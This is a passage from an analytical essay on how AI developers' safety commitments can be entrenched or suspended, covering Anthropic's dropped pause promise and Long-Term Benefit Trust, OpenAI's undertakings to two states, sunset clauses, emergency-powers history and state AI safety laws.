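Karnofsky's best evidence is about security. To meet the old policy's standard, Anthropic put much of its effort into a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems, which make it slower to steal something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated insiders with authorised access to the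 weights. If Anthropic had entrenched the standard, it would have been stuck with a rule that was ambiguous and based on a guess.

He also credits the old policy with a success. Making the models resist attempts to extract weapons advice required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and he doubts that Anthropic would have managed it without something like the RSP. He thinks promises work best when their targets are difficult but achievable, as this one turned out to be.

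These arguments are persuasive about technical safeguards but less persuasive against the promise to pause, which did not commit Anthropic to any particular technique. Karnofsky argues against the pause for a different reason. He thinks stopping alone would often be a mistake because rivals would carry on. Since Anthropic could not prove the danger, he also expects that it would look alarmist and make a real warning less credible later. He accepts that a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, and he has described what they might be in a private document. Because the document is private, outsiders cannot use it to tell whether Anthropic is passing up a pause that he would have recommended.

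Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. One commenter on his post was astonished that so few people had mentioned the financial interests of those defending the change. Such ties are a reason to want someone else to check his reasoning, though they don't refute it.

### Who had relied on the promise?

Many critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but still think Anthropic broke its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky published his post, holds both views. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to a mast. Another commenter, who writes as aysja, said the change broke "a meaningful promise" and that people had made career decisions because of that promise.

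Zvi gives an example of how firmly some employees defended the old policy. When a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger now says he was only describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Zvi finds this hard to reconcile with a plain reading of the exchange.

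Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment, and that the company and many employees had made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they were, which he called poor judgement. He disagreed about regulation, because he thought the early policies were meant to make it easier to write such rules into law.

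Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in his critics' complaint, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. It is fair to want specifics, because most of the evidence consists of recollections of private conversations, and the written policy did allow for changes. But if a company benefits from an impression it knows is false, it has a duty to correct it, and several of the people who gave the impression in this case were senior.

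Levinson's account helps explain why people's heavy reliance on the promise did so little to protect it. The people who had planned around the pause included employees, outside researchers and people who had held back their criticism. They could complain or leave, but they had no vote and no obvious claim in court. Customers and investors had more power over the company but less reason to want a pause.

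Williams and Freund, of GovAI, at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but later came to see it more favorably. They say Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly. They think the second option would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its share of the risk was small even when it was not. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments and cite Anthropic as the reason, without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones, which partly make up for the loss.

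Anthropic's fourth option was to keep the promise and let a body with no financial stake release the company from it. The rule on marginal-risk arguments is a partial version of this, but the board can amend that rule as easily as it removed the pause.

The dispute resumed when Anthropic went public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the shares began trading, accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a press release from an organisation that signed the statement, calls the signatories a "rare coalition". They include the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting AI development to go faster. The statement does not mention the pause by name. If it refers to the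 pause, "quietly" is the wrong word, since Anthropic announced the change and defended it at length, though "weakened" is harder to dispute.

Zvi wrote that after February there were "no commitments, only statements of intent". He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period to its own significant disadvantage. The company's pause in releasing new advanced models began at the end of November and could become such a case, but it is too recent to judge.

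### What could hold Anthropic to a commitment?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, explains that this requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

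This duty would do little to stop a suspension. Delaware law, which governs the company, lets courts accept almost any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably strike. Only stockholders, not members of the public, can sue over it, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The status is more useful for helping directors defend themselves against investors when they choose an expensive safeguard.

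Ending Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation takes a proposal from the board and a majority of the stockholders' votes, unless the company's charter requires more. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so they could supply that majority themselves. They would still need the board to propose the change, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. The process might take about a month, since a listed company generally has to inform its stockholders at least 20 days before such a change.

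The LTBT's power over board seats is therefore Anthropic's strongest protection. Anthropic created a special class of stock for the trust that has no economic value but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, that means four of the seven. The trustees choose their own successors. If they learned that the board was about to approve a reckless suspension, they could presumably replace their directors within days.

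A trust entitled to choose most of a company's directors may still lack a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who studied the company's charter, found in October that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. The remaining directors were split evenly between those chosen by the trust and those chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

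It is harder to find out who can take the trust's power away. The charter that loops examined allowed the company to convert the trust's special stock into ordinary stock, but only if the trust consented and large majorities of several classes of stockholders approved. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes a safeguard for stockholders that lets a large enough supermajority of them change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grows over time because the designers expected the company to need less room for experiment and more commitment as its technology became more powerful.

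A rule that is easy to fix while it is new and harder to change as the stakes rise is a sensible answer to Karnofsky's worry about early mistakes. But the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot see how large the supermajority is or how quickly stockholders could assemble it. If a few large investors held enough stock, they might easily reach even a high threshold.

The stock-market listing also changed who has the votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Non-founder employees receive a separate class of stock that carries votes only on limited matters. They might be a real check, since many joined because of the company's stated concern for safety. But OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's also tend to own shares that could lose value if the trust stopped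 a release. Mowshowitz expects the trust to gain real control only after enough founders have left. He also thinks it still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

The founders' special class of shares shows how quickly such structures can change. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its stockholders to approve a new class of shares for the founders. The plan was in the prospectus by October 26, and the shares began trading on November 19. The trust kept its board majority, but the founders, whom it might one day have to restrain, gained power.

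### OpenAI's undertakings to two states

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it gave outsiders some power to hold it to its commitments. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could each have gone to court to stop the non-profit from giving up control of its business. They allowed the restructuring after OpenAI accepted a set of conditions.

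The Delaware terms are more detailed on safety. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the company's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, which is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance the two. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings. California's attorney general obtained similar assurances in a signed agreement.

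OpenAI's board cannot lawfully drop these terms on its own, which makes them harder to undo than anything in either company's safety framework. But the attorneys general could agree to loosen them or choose not to enforce them, and voters elect both officials every four years. OpenAI has to give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in its governance, but an attorney general who disliked a change would then have to negotiate or sue. A change could probably take effect soon after the notice if neither state objected, but a court case over it could last for months or years.

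The conditions also entrench the committee's authority to halt a dangerous release but do not require the committee to use it. Nor do they fix the contents of the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could weaken it without breaking its commitments to either state, as long as the committee did not object. The committee's independence is also limited. The terms required only two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to have no seat on the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange this.

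In Fortune (2026), a researcher who wrote a paper on such arrangements argues that those in charge are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He also thinks the attempt to remove Altman made OpenAI less safe, because the directors and many of the researchers who cared most about safety are now gone. If he is right, a committee that halted a major release might lose its members even if it won the legal argument. An attorney general's backing would make that less likely, since employees and investors cannot remove a state official.

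The table sets out how easily each commitment could be undone.

| Commitment | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP | The board, after consulting the LTBT | On the day it publishes the new text |
| Anthropic's public benefit status | The board and a majority of stockholder votes, unless the charter requires more | About a month |
| The LTBT's power to elect most directors | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Unclear, because the trust agreement is not public |
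| OpenAI's undertakings | OpenAI with the attorneys general's agreement, or without their objection | Soon after notice if neither objects; months or years if one sues |

### Entrenching a few rules and the way to change them

Karnofsky and his critics disagree about which is less reliable, a rule written years in advance or a developer deciding under pressure. Suppose that, in 100 future crises, a commitment requires the right thing in 60 and the wrong thing in 40. A developer that could never change it would act rightly 60 times. Now suppose the developer can drop the commitment. It always does so when the commitment is wrong, but out of self-interest it also does so in half the cases where the commitment is right. It would act rightly 70 times, which supports Karnofsky. If the commitment were right in 80 cases, however, the developer that could never change it would act rightly 80 times,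 and the one that could drop it only 60.

A third arrangement does better than both in each case. The developer can drop the commitment only if an independent body consents, and that body wrongly approves a fifth of the bad requests and wrongly refuses three-tenths of the good ones. The developer then acts rightly 82 times if the commitment is right in 60 cases, and 86 times if it is right in 80. These figures are invented and assume that all mistakes are equally bad, but they illustrate why it can make sense to entrench the procedure for changing a rule even when nobody is sure the rule is right. If the independent body approved every request, the result would be the same as letting the developer decide alone.

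Economists have reached a similar conclusion about contracts. Oliver Hart, a signatory of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, shared a Nobel Prize for work on contracts that cannot cover every event. He argued that when a contract leaves something open, it matters a great deal who has the right to decide it.

A developer could therefore leave its filters, tests and thresholds in an ordinary policy that it can revise every month, and entrench only a few rules in its charter. At Anthropic they might be these:

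- Nobody may hide the suspension of a safeguard from the board or the LTBT.
- Nobody may knowingly weaken the protection of model weights without the LTBT's consent.
- The LTBT must consent to any change in these rules, including this one.

The first rule passes the test that the Human Rights Committee applied to imprisonment for debt, because no emergency would give a company good reason to deceive its overseers. The second requires consent to a reduction in security but doesn't specify any particular control, so engineers could still replace an outdated measure with a better one. The last states explicitly what German lawyers have to infer. Delaware law allows a company to give one class of stock a veto over specified charter changes, so Anthropic could attach these rights to the stock that the LTBT already holds.

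The company could add a notice period, perhaps 90 days, before any amendment that lowers a safeguard takes effect, while letting stricter rules apply at once. In February 2026, that would have given the people who had relied on the pause three months to object before it disappeared. It would not have saved the pause if the board had stuck to its decision. Karnofsky wants some friction in the process, though less than he encountered.

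Williams and Freund suggest other promises that would be easy to keep, such as minimum spending or staffing for the roadmap's goals, or a requirement that the board approve any model above a certain capability before its release. These would fit Karnofsky's preference for targets that a company can meet, unlike a promise to keep catastrophic risk low whatever competitors do. Anthropic has already dropped a promise of that kind, which only its own board protected.

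Short rules leave a lot to interpretation. A company that wanted to relax its security could argue that the new arrangement was different but no weaker, much as most of the German judges found that secret wiretaps left the constitution's principles intact. The LTBT would need the right to settle such questions itself, and enough technical help to do so. The founders would also have to agree to all this while they still have the votes to refuse. Elster's later work gives little reason to expect that they would, since people with power more often bind their successors than themselves. But the founders will not control Anthropic forever, and they may more readily accept a rule that they expect to restrain mainly their successors.

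## Do time limits bring emergency measures to an end?

A developer would need some way to end a suspension, even if it had entrenched its rules on who may approve one. One option is a sunset provision, a clause that ends a measure on a set date unless somebody renews it. The leading developers' escape clauses contain no expiry dates, so nobody knows how well sunset provisions would work in a company. Governments have used them many times, with mixed results.

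### Who has to find the votes

An expiry date can end an emergency measure because its supporters then need a majority to renew it, whereas without one its opponents need a majority to repeal it. Suppose a legislature of 100 members has passed an emergency measure, and any new law takes 51 votes. A year later, 45 members want to keep the measure, 45 want to end it, and ten would rather not vote. Neither side has 51 votes, so the measure ends if it has an expiry date and stays in force if it doesn't.

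A veto makes the difference larger, because a president who wants to keep a measure can veto its repeal but not its expiry.

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen argues that a legislature that acts in stages can learn from the first stage before it decides on the next. He would therefore make temporary laws the default response to newly recognised risks, about which legislators know least at the start. The drawback is that legislators must put time and political effort into the same question again. A developer facing a sudden crisis is in a similar position, since it will probably know much more about a rival's model or a cyberattack after a month than on the first day.

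An expiry date can also make a bad measure easier to pass, because doubters may accept it for a year even if they would reject a permanent version. Whether that compromise is reasonable depends on how likely the measure is to end on time.

### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a US Senate committee found four national emergencies still in effect. The oldest was a banking emergency that Franklin Roosevelt had declared in 1933, and one of the newest concerned a postal strike. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which cancelled the powers that came from the old emergencies and put a time limit on new ones. A declaration ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice that it continues, according to *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental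 & Energy Law Program.

There are now many more emergencies than in 1973. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* reports that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted 51 in force on November 5, 2026. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest on November 14, 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but in November President Trump renewed the emergency for another year. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in September he also renewed the emergency George W. Bush declared after the September 11 attacks, its 25th annual renewal in a row.

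Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for economic sanctions, such as freezing the property of foreign officials, so their number makes the situation sound more dramatic than it is. Presidents renew them to keep the sanctions in force. But this is also a reason temporary powers last, because ending an emergency means giving up the policies that depend on it.

The time limit on US national emergencies is weak because the president both uses the emergency powers and decides whether to renew them. Renewal requires a brief written notice but no vote in Congress. Diamond points out in *One Emergency After Another* (2026) that Trump extended his national energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation.

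Congress had meant to keep a stronger check for itself. Under the original National Emergencies Act, the two chambers could end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each and does not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress cannot change people's legal rights by a resolution that the president has no chance to veto. The ruling made the Act's check invalid too, and Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. To end an emergency against the president's wishes, Congress now needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep it going if everyone votes.

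In 2019, for example, Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Because majorities in both chambers opposed the emergency, it would have ended if it had needed Congress's approval to continue, and it would also have ended under the original rule.

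*Chadha* removed Congress's check but left the president's powers in place. A developer could guard against a similar outcome by specifying that the power to suspend commitments lapses if a court or a later board strikes out the trustees' right to end a suspension.

### Emergencies that did end

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, last updated in June 2026, records what happened to 91 declarations. Presidents ended most of the emergencies that are no longer in effect. Congress ended only one, the COVID-19 emergency, through a resolution that President Biden signed in April 2023. He had already planned to let that emergency end a month later.

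The time limit does seem to end emergencies that nobody cares enough to renew. At least four emergencies, including one over the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009, have no recorded termination or renewal, so by the Act's terms they should have lapsed after a year. The list also records that one emergency, over Russian uranium, formally expired in 2013, but a year earlier President Obama had declared a new one that protected the same property.

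Presidents have even used emergencies to get around the expiry dates of other laws. Six declarations on the list are titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". Presidents issued them to keep the regulations in force when Congress's temporary export law lapsed. The latest dates from August 2001, and Trump renewed it in August 2025. A developer could do something similar by letting one suspension expire on schedule and starting another the next day for a slightly different reason. A sunset provision therefore needs a rule that suspending the same safeguard again requires the same consent as a renewal.

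Someone must also notice when a deadline has passed. A separate Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House issued the renewal notice late. The president renewed it anyway, and it is still in force. The Act also requires Congress to review each emergency every six months, but The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* notes that Congress has almost never done so.

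Reformers want emergencies to expire by default. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bipartisan bill, would end every emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. According to The Preamble, a House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. The law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver propose a limit of 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, EconoTimes reports.

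For a developer, the equivalent would be a suspension that ends unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) or a similar body agrees to extend it. If the chief executive could renew it, the expiry date would only require the company to write a renewal notice from time to time.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

The PATRIOT Act is a better test, because Congress itself had to vote to keep the temporary powers. It passed the Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, to expand the government's surveillance powers. Some members were uneasy, and Congress made sixteen of the surveillance provisions expire at the end of 2005.

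After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen permanent in March 2006. It gave the other two a new expiry date, and it set the same date for a related power from a 2004 law. These were the three that remained temporary:

- Roving wiretaps let investigators follow a target who keeps changing phones, without a new court order for each one.
- Section 215 let them obtain business records and other "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation.
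- The "lone wolf" provision let them watch a foreign terrorism suspect who had no known link to a foreign group.

Congress extended all three repeatedly. They lapsed on June 1, 2015, and Congress restored them the next day with changes. They lapsed again in March 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal. By then the two original provisions had lasted more than 18 years, although Congress had first approved them for about four.

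By numbers alone, this is a poor record, but the 2015 deadline helped end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which a permanent law might not have done. The government had been collecting the records of millions of people under section 215 since 2006, but the public learned this only in 2013, from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise the programme. Its supporters then needed a new vote within weeks, and to get one they had to accept a law that ended bulk collection.

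This fits Gersen's argument that legislators can learn between votes. However, Congress also renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, while the programme was secret and the public could not object to it. The reviews led to reform only after someone leaked the facts. An AI company's trustees would have the same problem if the company told them a suspension was going well and they had no other source of information.

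Legislatures can also defeat an expiry date by copying temporary powers into ordinary law, as Britain did in 2000 and France in 2017.

### Ackerman's escalator

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wanted renewals to become harder each time. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposed that after a terrorist attack a president could act alone only until the legislature had time to vote. A simple majority could then keep the emergency going for about two months. Extending it would take 60% of the vote for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% from then on.

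In a legislature of 100 members, an emergency would need 51 votes to start, then 60, 70 and 80 votes for successive two-month renewals. It would last two months if 55 members supported it throughout, four months if 65 did, and six months if 79 did. At the 80-vote step, 21 members could end it by withholding their votes, even if the other 79 wanted it to continue.

Ackerman expected that requiring a four-fifths legislative vote to extend emergency powers would end almost every emergency fairly soon, because few governments can keep that much support for long. The requirement should also affect a president's behavior from the start, since a president who will need opposition votes in a few months has a reason to explain what the powers are achieving and to avoid using them against the opposition.

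An obvious objection is that a small minority could end a state of emergency while the danger is still real, or demand favours in return for its votes. Ackerman largely answers that ordinary law would still be in force, and that a legislature can change it if a danger turns out to be permanent. Repeated attacks are another problem. If each one started a new emergency at 51 votes, a long campaign of terrorism could keep the required majority at its lowest level.

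Governments may avoid a strict procedure if an easier one is available. Under South Africa's constitution, a majority of parliament's members can first extend a state of emergency for up to three months, but each later extension requires 60%. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it a month at a time. It was the country's longest emergency of recent times, lasting about two years, and the 60% rule never applied. The government may have had good reasons for using the statute, since a pandemic is a natural disaster. An AI developer could avoid a strict procedure even more easily if its board can amend the safety framework.

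### The escalator on a small board

Ackerman's percentages are somewhat less effective in a small group, because they have to be rounded up to whole votes. On a board of five, a majority and 60% both require three votes, while 70% and 80% both require four. That leaves two steps instead of four, so three directors could keep a suspension going for four months, and four could keep it going forever, even if the fifth objected.

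The table shows how many votes are needed to continue a suspension and, in brackets, how many members could end it by withholding their votes. The figures apply if every seat is filled and abstentions count against renewal.

| When the vote takes place | Share needed | 100 members | Five members | Seven members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | More than half | 51 (50) | 3 (3) | 4 (4) |
| After two months | 60% | 60 (41) | 3 (3) | 5 (3) |
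| After four months | 70% | 70 (31) | 4 (2) | 5 (3) |
| After six months, then every two months | 80% | 80 (21) | 4 (2) | 6 (2) |

A board of seven does slightly better, with three distinct steps. Anthropic's full board has seven directors, four of whom the LTBT may elect. If the other three all supported a suspension, they would need the vote of one of the trust's directors at the start, two after two months and three after six. On a board of five, a company could restore the missing step by requiring unanimity after six months, but a single stubborn or mistaken director could then end a suspension that was still needed.

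An escalator requires a larger majority each time emergency powers are renewed, but the size of the majority matters less than who votes. Ackerman relied on an opposition party that wants the government to fail and will look for weaknesses in its case. Company directors usually try to agree, and most of them would share in any profit from suspending a safety commitment, so a four-fifths majority might be quite easy to get. An escalator would probably do more good among trustees with no financial stake, or if later renewals required votes from both the board and the trustees.

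### How long should an AI suspension last?

AI models improve a lot in a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reported that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's tasks mostly involve software.

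If that pace continued, time horizons would grow about 1.2-fold in 30 days, 1.5-fold in two months, 3.2-fold in six months and tenfold in a year. The best public models now have time horizons of about 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. If trustees approved a six-month suspension today, that figure could reach about 86 hours by the time the suspension ended. If the suspension covered any models the company released in that time, the trustees would have approved lower safeguards for systems that did not exist when they voted.

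These figures measure ability, so a model that can handle tasks three times as long is not necessarily three times as dangerous, and it might also be better at defence. But the original risk assessment would still be out of date. This would be less of a problem for a suspension that covered only one existing model, although people would still find new ways to misuse that model, and other developers would release stronger ones.

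The pace is a reason for periods closer to 30 days than to Ackerman's two months, and well below the six months that Rome allowed its dictators. But very frequent renewals can end good suspensions as well as bad ones. Take the hypothetical independent body from the earlier example on entrenchment, which wrongly approved a fifth of bad requests and wrongly refused three-tenths of good ones. If a suspension needed its approval three times, and each decision were independent of the others, a bad suspension would survive all three votes less than 1% of the time, but a good one would survive only about 34% of the time.

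In practice, the same trustees, with much the same information, would tend to repeat their first answer, so the decisions would not be independent and both figures would be higher. The long run of American renewals suggests that approval can become a habit. A developer could make each review more rigorous by requiring new evidence, such as a test of whether the suspension had helped, and by having someone other than the suspension's original sponsors present the case for ending it.

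A deadline also puts useful pressure on staff, like the "forcing functions" that Karnofsky valued in Anthropic's old policy. Engineers would know that in 30 days the company must either withdraw the model or have its safeguards ready.

### Ending a suspension when something happens

A suspension could also end with an event instead of on a set date. If a developer lowers a safeguard so that its model can help stop a cyberattack, it seems natural for the suspension to last until the attack is over. A set date could fall before the attack ends or long after.

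A measure that is meant to last until a particular event may never end, because the event may never happen or the people who benefit from the measure may decide whether it has. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) justifies the latest renewal partly by saying that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", and notes that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981. Both statements may be true, but an emergency that lasts until relations are normal could continue for another 47 years. An AI developer that suspends its safety commitments until rivals adopt better safeguards could keep them suspended for just as long.

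The release of a new model is easier to identify and usually public. If permission to suspend a safeguard applied only to one named model, the company would have to make its case again for the next. Trustees would then not be approving systems they had never seen, and reviews would come more often when faster progress led the company to release models more often.

If a suspension lasts until a new model is released, the developer partly controls when it ends. It could keep improving an existing model under the same name, delay a release to prolong the suspension, or use a new model internally for months before releasing it. A more reliable rule would end the suspension after 30 days, when a substantially more capable model came into use, even internally, or when the original threat ended, whichever came first. A company that disputed whether either of the last two events had happened would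 then gain a few weeks at most.

### What expires and what does not

An expiry date ends a permission but does not undo what people did under it. The PATRIOT Act's lapsed powers even continued to apply to investigations begun before the deadline. For AI, the effect of a time limit depends on which safeguard was suspended.

If a developer switches off the filters on a model that it runs on its own computers, harmful answers accumulate until the filters are back on. If people misused the model at a steady rate, ending the suspension after 30 days instead of 90 might prevent about two-thirds of those answers.

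Time limits are harder to apply to training, because the trained model remains after the limit expires. Suppose a company suspends a rule against training more capable models until its security is ready, and the suspension expires after two months. If the company may go on using a model it trained in that time, the suspension has in effect become permanent. The clause would have to include a rule for such models, for instance that the company must lock them away until its security meets the original standard.

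A time limit is almost useless if the developer publishes a model's weights, since it cannot recall the copies. Ackerman's escalator would then require the smallest majority at the first vote, which would be the only one that mattered. A company would instead need to require a four-fifths majority at the first vote for any act that nobody can reverse.

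## Who outside the company can check a claimed emergency?

Trustees who vote on a suspension will usually depend on the company for information about the crisis. Legislators and judges have a similar problem when a government declares an emergency, because the government holds most of the evidence for it. Courts have sometimes trusted that evidence too readily, though at times they have found ways to limit a government without seeing its evidence.

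### What three courts asked

In 1942 the US Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens, and the government held them in camps. Fred Korematsu, who was born in California, stayed, and a court convicted him of disobeying the removal order. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three. The majority accepted the military's judgement that some people of Japanese descent were disloyal and that there had been no time to identify them.

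The government's lawyers had reason to doubt this. General John DeWitt, who gave the order, had reported illicit signals from the coast to Japanese ships, but the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had found no evidence of them. Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote to warn the Court, but after the War Department objected, the final brief included only a vague version.

The War Department had also altered DeWitt's report. In his first version, DeWitt wrote that more time would not have helped, because nobody could tell the loyal from the disloyal. The published version said there was too little time to tell them apart, and the Supreme Court deferred to that claim of urgency. Researchers found these documents decades later, and a federal judge threw out the conviction in 1983.

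In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court did not defer to President Truman. He had seized most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, which he said would endanger American soldiers. The Court ruled against him six to three without finding that the danger was false. It held that neither the Constitution nor any statute let him take the mills, and noted that Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. The judges could decide this without seeing military secrets. Truman returned the mills, and the union struck for 53 days.

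The British case known as Belmarsh, after the London prison that held several of the men, falls between these two. After the September 11 attacks, Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial if it could not deport them. To do this, Britain derogated from the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights. Nine detainees appealed to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, which ruled in December 2004.

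Only one of the nine judges, Lord Hoffmann, denied that there was an emergency threatening the life of the nation. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, thought this was a largely political question on which the government's view deserved great weight. But eight of the nine ruled against the detentions. The majority found the measure disproportionate and discriminatory, because British suspects could be just as dangerous and the government managed them without locking them up indefinitely. A foreign suspect could also go free by leaving the country, and one had moved to France.

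British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so after the ruling the men remained in custody or under similar restrictions until Parliament replaced the law in March 2005. The new law allowed restrictions short of prison, such as curfews, and applied to British citizens too.

A reviewer can ask whether there is an emergency and, separately, whether it calls for a particular measure. The answer to the first question often depends on secret information and predictions, but a reviewer can answer much of the second by comparing the measure with the government's own account of the danger.

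The same approach would work for AI. A judge or auditor may be unable to tell whether a rival's unreleased model is dangerous. But if a developer says it must help hospitals stop a cyberattack, the reviewer can ask why it also turned off its biological-weapons filters, or why it offered the model to every customer instead of only to a few defenders.

### Should reviewers defer in a crisis?

In their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance*, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges should usually leave emergency decisions to the government and return to their ordinary scrutiny once the crisis ends. They say the executive has better information than judges and can act faster and in secret, while judges may block a measure that would have saved lives. Posner and Vermeule accept that governments make mistakes and abuse their powers, but see no good reason to think that they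 do so more in emergencies than in normal times.

David Cole, a law professor who has represented people detained in terrorism cases, objected in a 2008 review, *No Reason to Believe*, that Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule were far more sceptical of judges than of the executive. He also argued that emergency measures often take liberty from a minority, especially foreigners, to make the majority feel safer, so voters have little reason to correct them. In an earlier article, *Judging the Next Emergency*, Cole accepted that courts often act too late to stop the first abuse, but he thought their rulings were still worthwhile because a government must take them into account in the next crisis.

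In *Korematsu*, the judges did lack information, as Posner and Vermeule would expect, but partly because the government withheld it. If a court will accept whatever officials tell it, they have little reason to tell the truth. Giving a badly informed reviewer access to the files may be the remedy.

Judges have less reason to defer to a company than to a government in that voters did not choose the company's executives to protect the public. But the case for deference is also stronger in one way, since a judge probably knows even less about how an AI model behaves than about what an army needs. The need to act quickly is a weaker reason for deference when a suspension can be reversed, because a court or regulator could review it a few days after it began.

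The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether courts and legislatures can restrain a government during a real emergency. *The Bound Executive*, a 2021 paper by the law professors Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, drew on a survey of more than 100 countries and found that legislatures, courts and regional governments had often constrained the national executive. This contradicts the view that emergencies leave the executive free to do as it likes. Courts insisted on proper legal procedures, reviewed whether restrictions on rights were justified, and sometimes told governments to do more against the virus.

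In April 2020, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service could not keep tracking infected people's phones unless the government began legislating to allow it. Parliament later passed such a law. Also that April, Malawi's High Court stopped a national lockdown the day before it was due to start, after campaigners argued that the government had made no provision for the poor.

Such interventions show that judges can act within days or weeks, but not how many unjustified measures went unchallenged. The pandemic was also unusually public, since anyone could read daily figures for infections and deaths. An AI developer might base its claim of an emergency on a test result that only its own staff had seen.

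### What three American states require

No court appears to have ruled on a developer's claim that an emergency justified lowering a safeguard. A case in the United States might arise under one of three state laws. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to comply with its own published framework for catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) impose the same duty in much the same words.

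| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must follow its own framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Must publish and justify a material change | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Must report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
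| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
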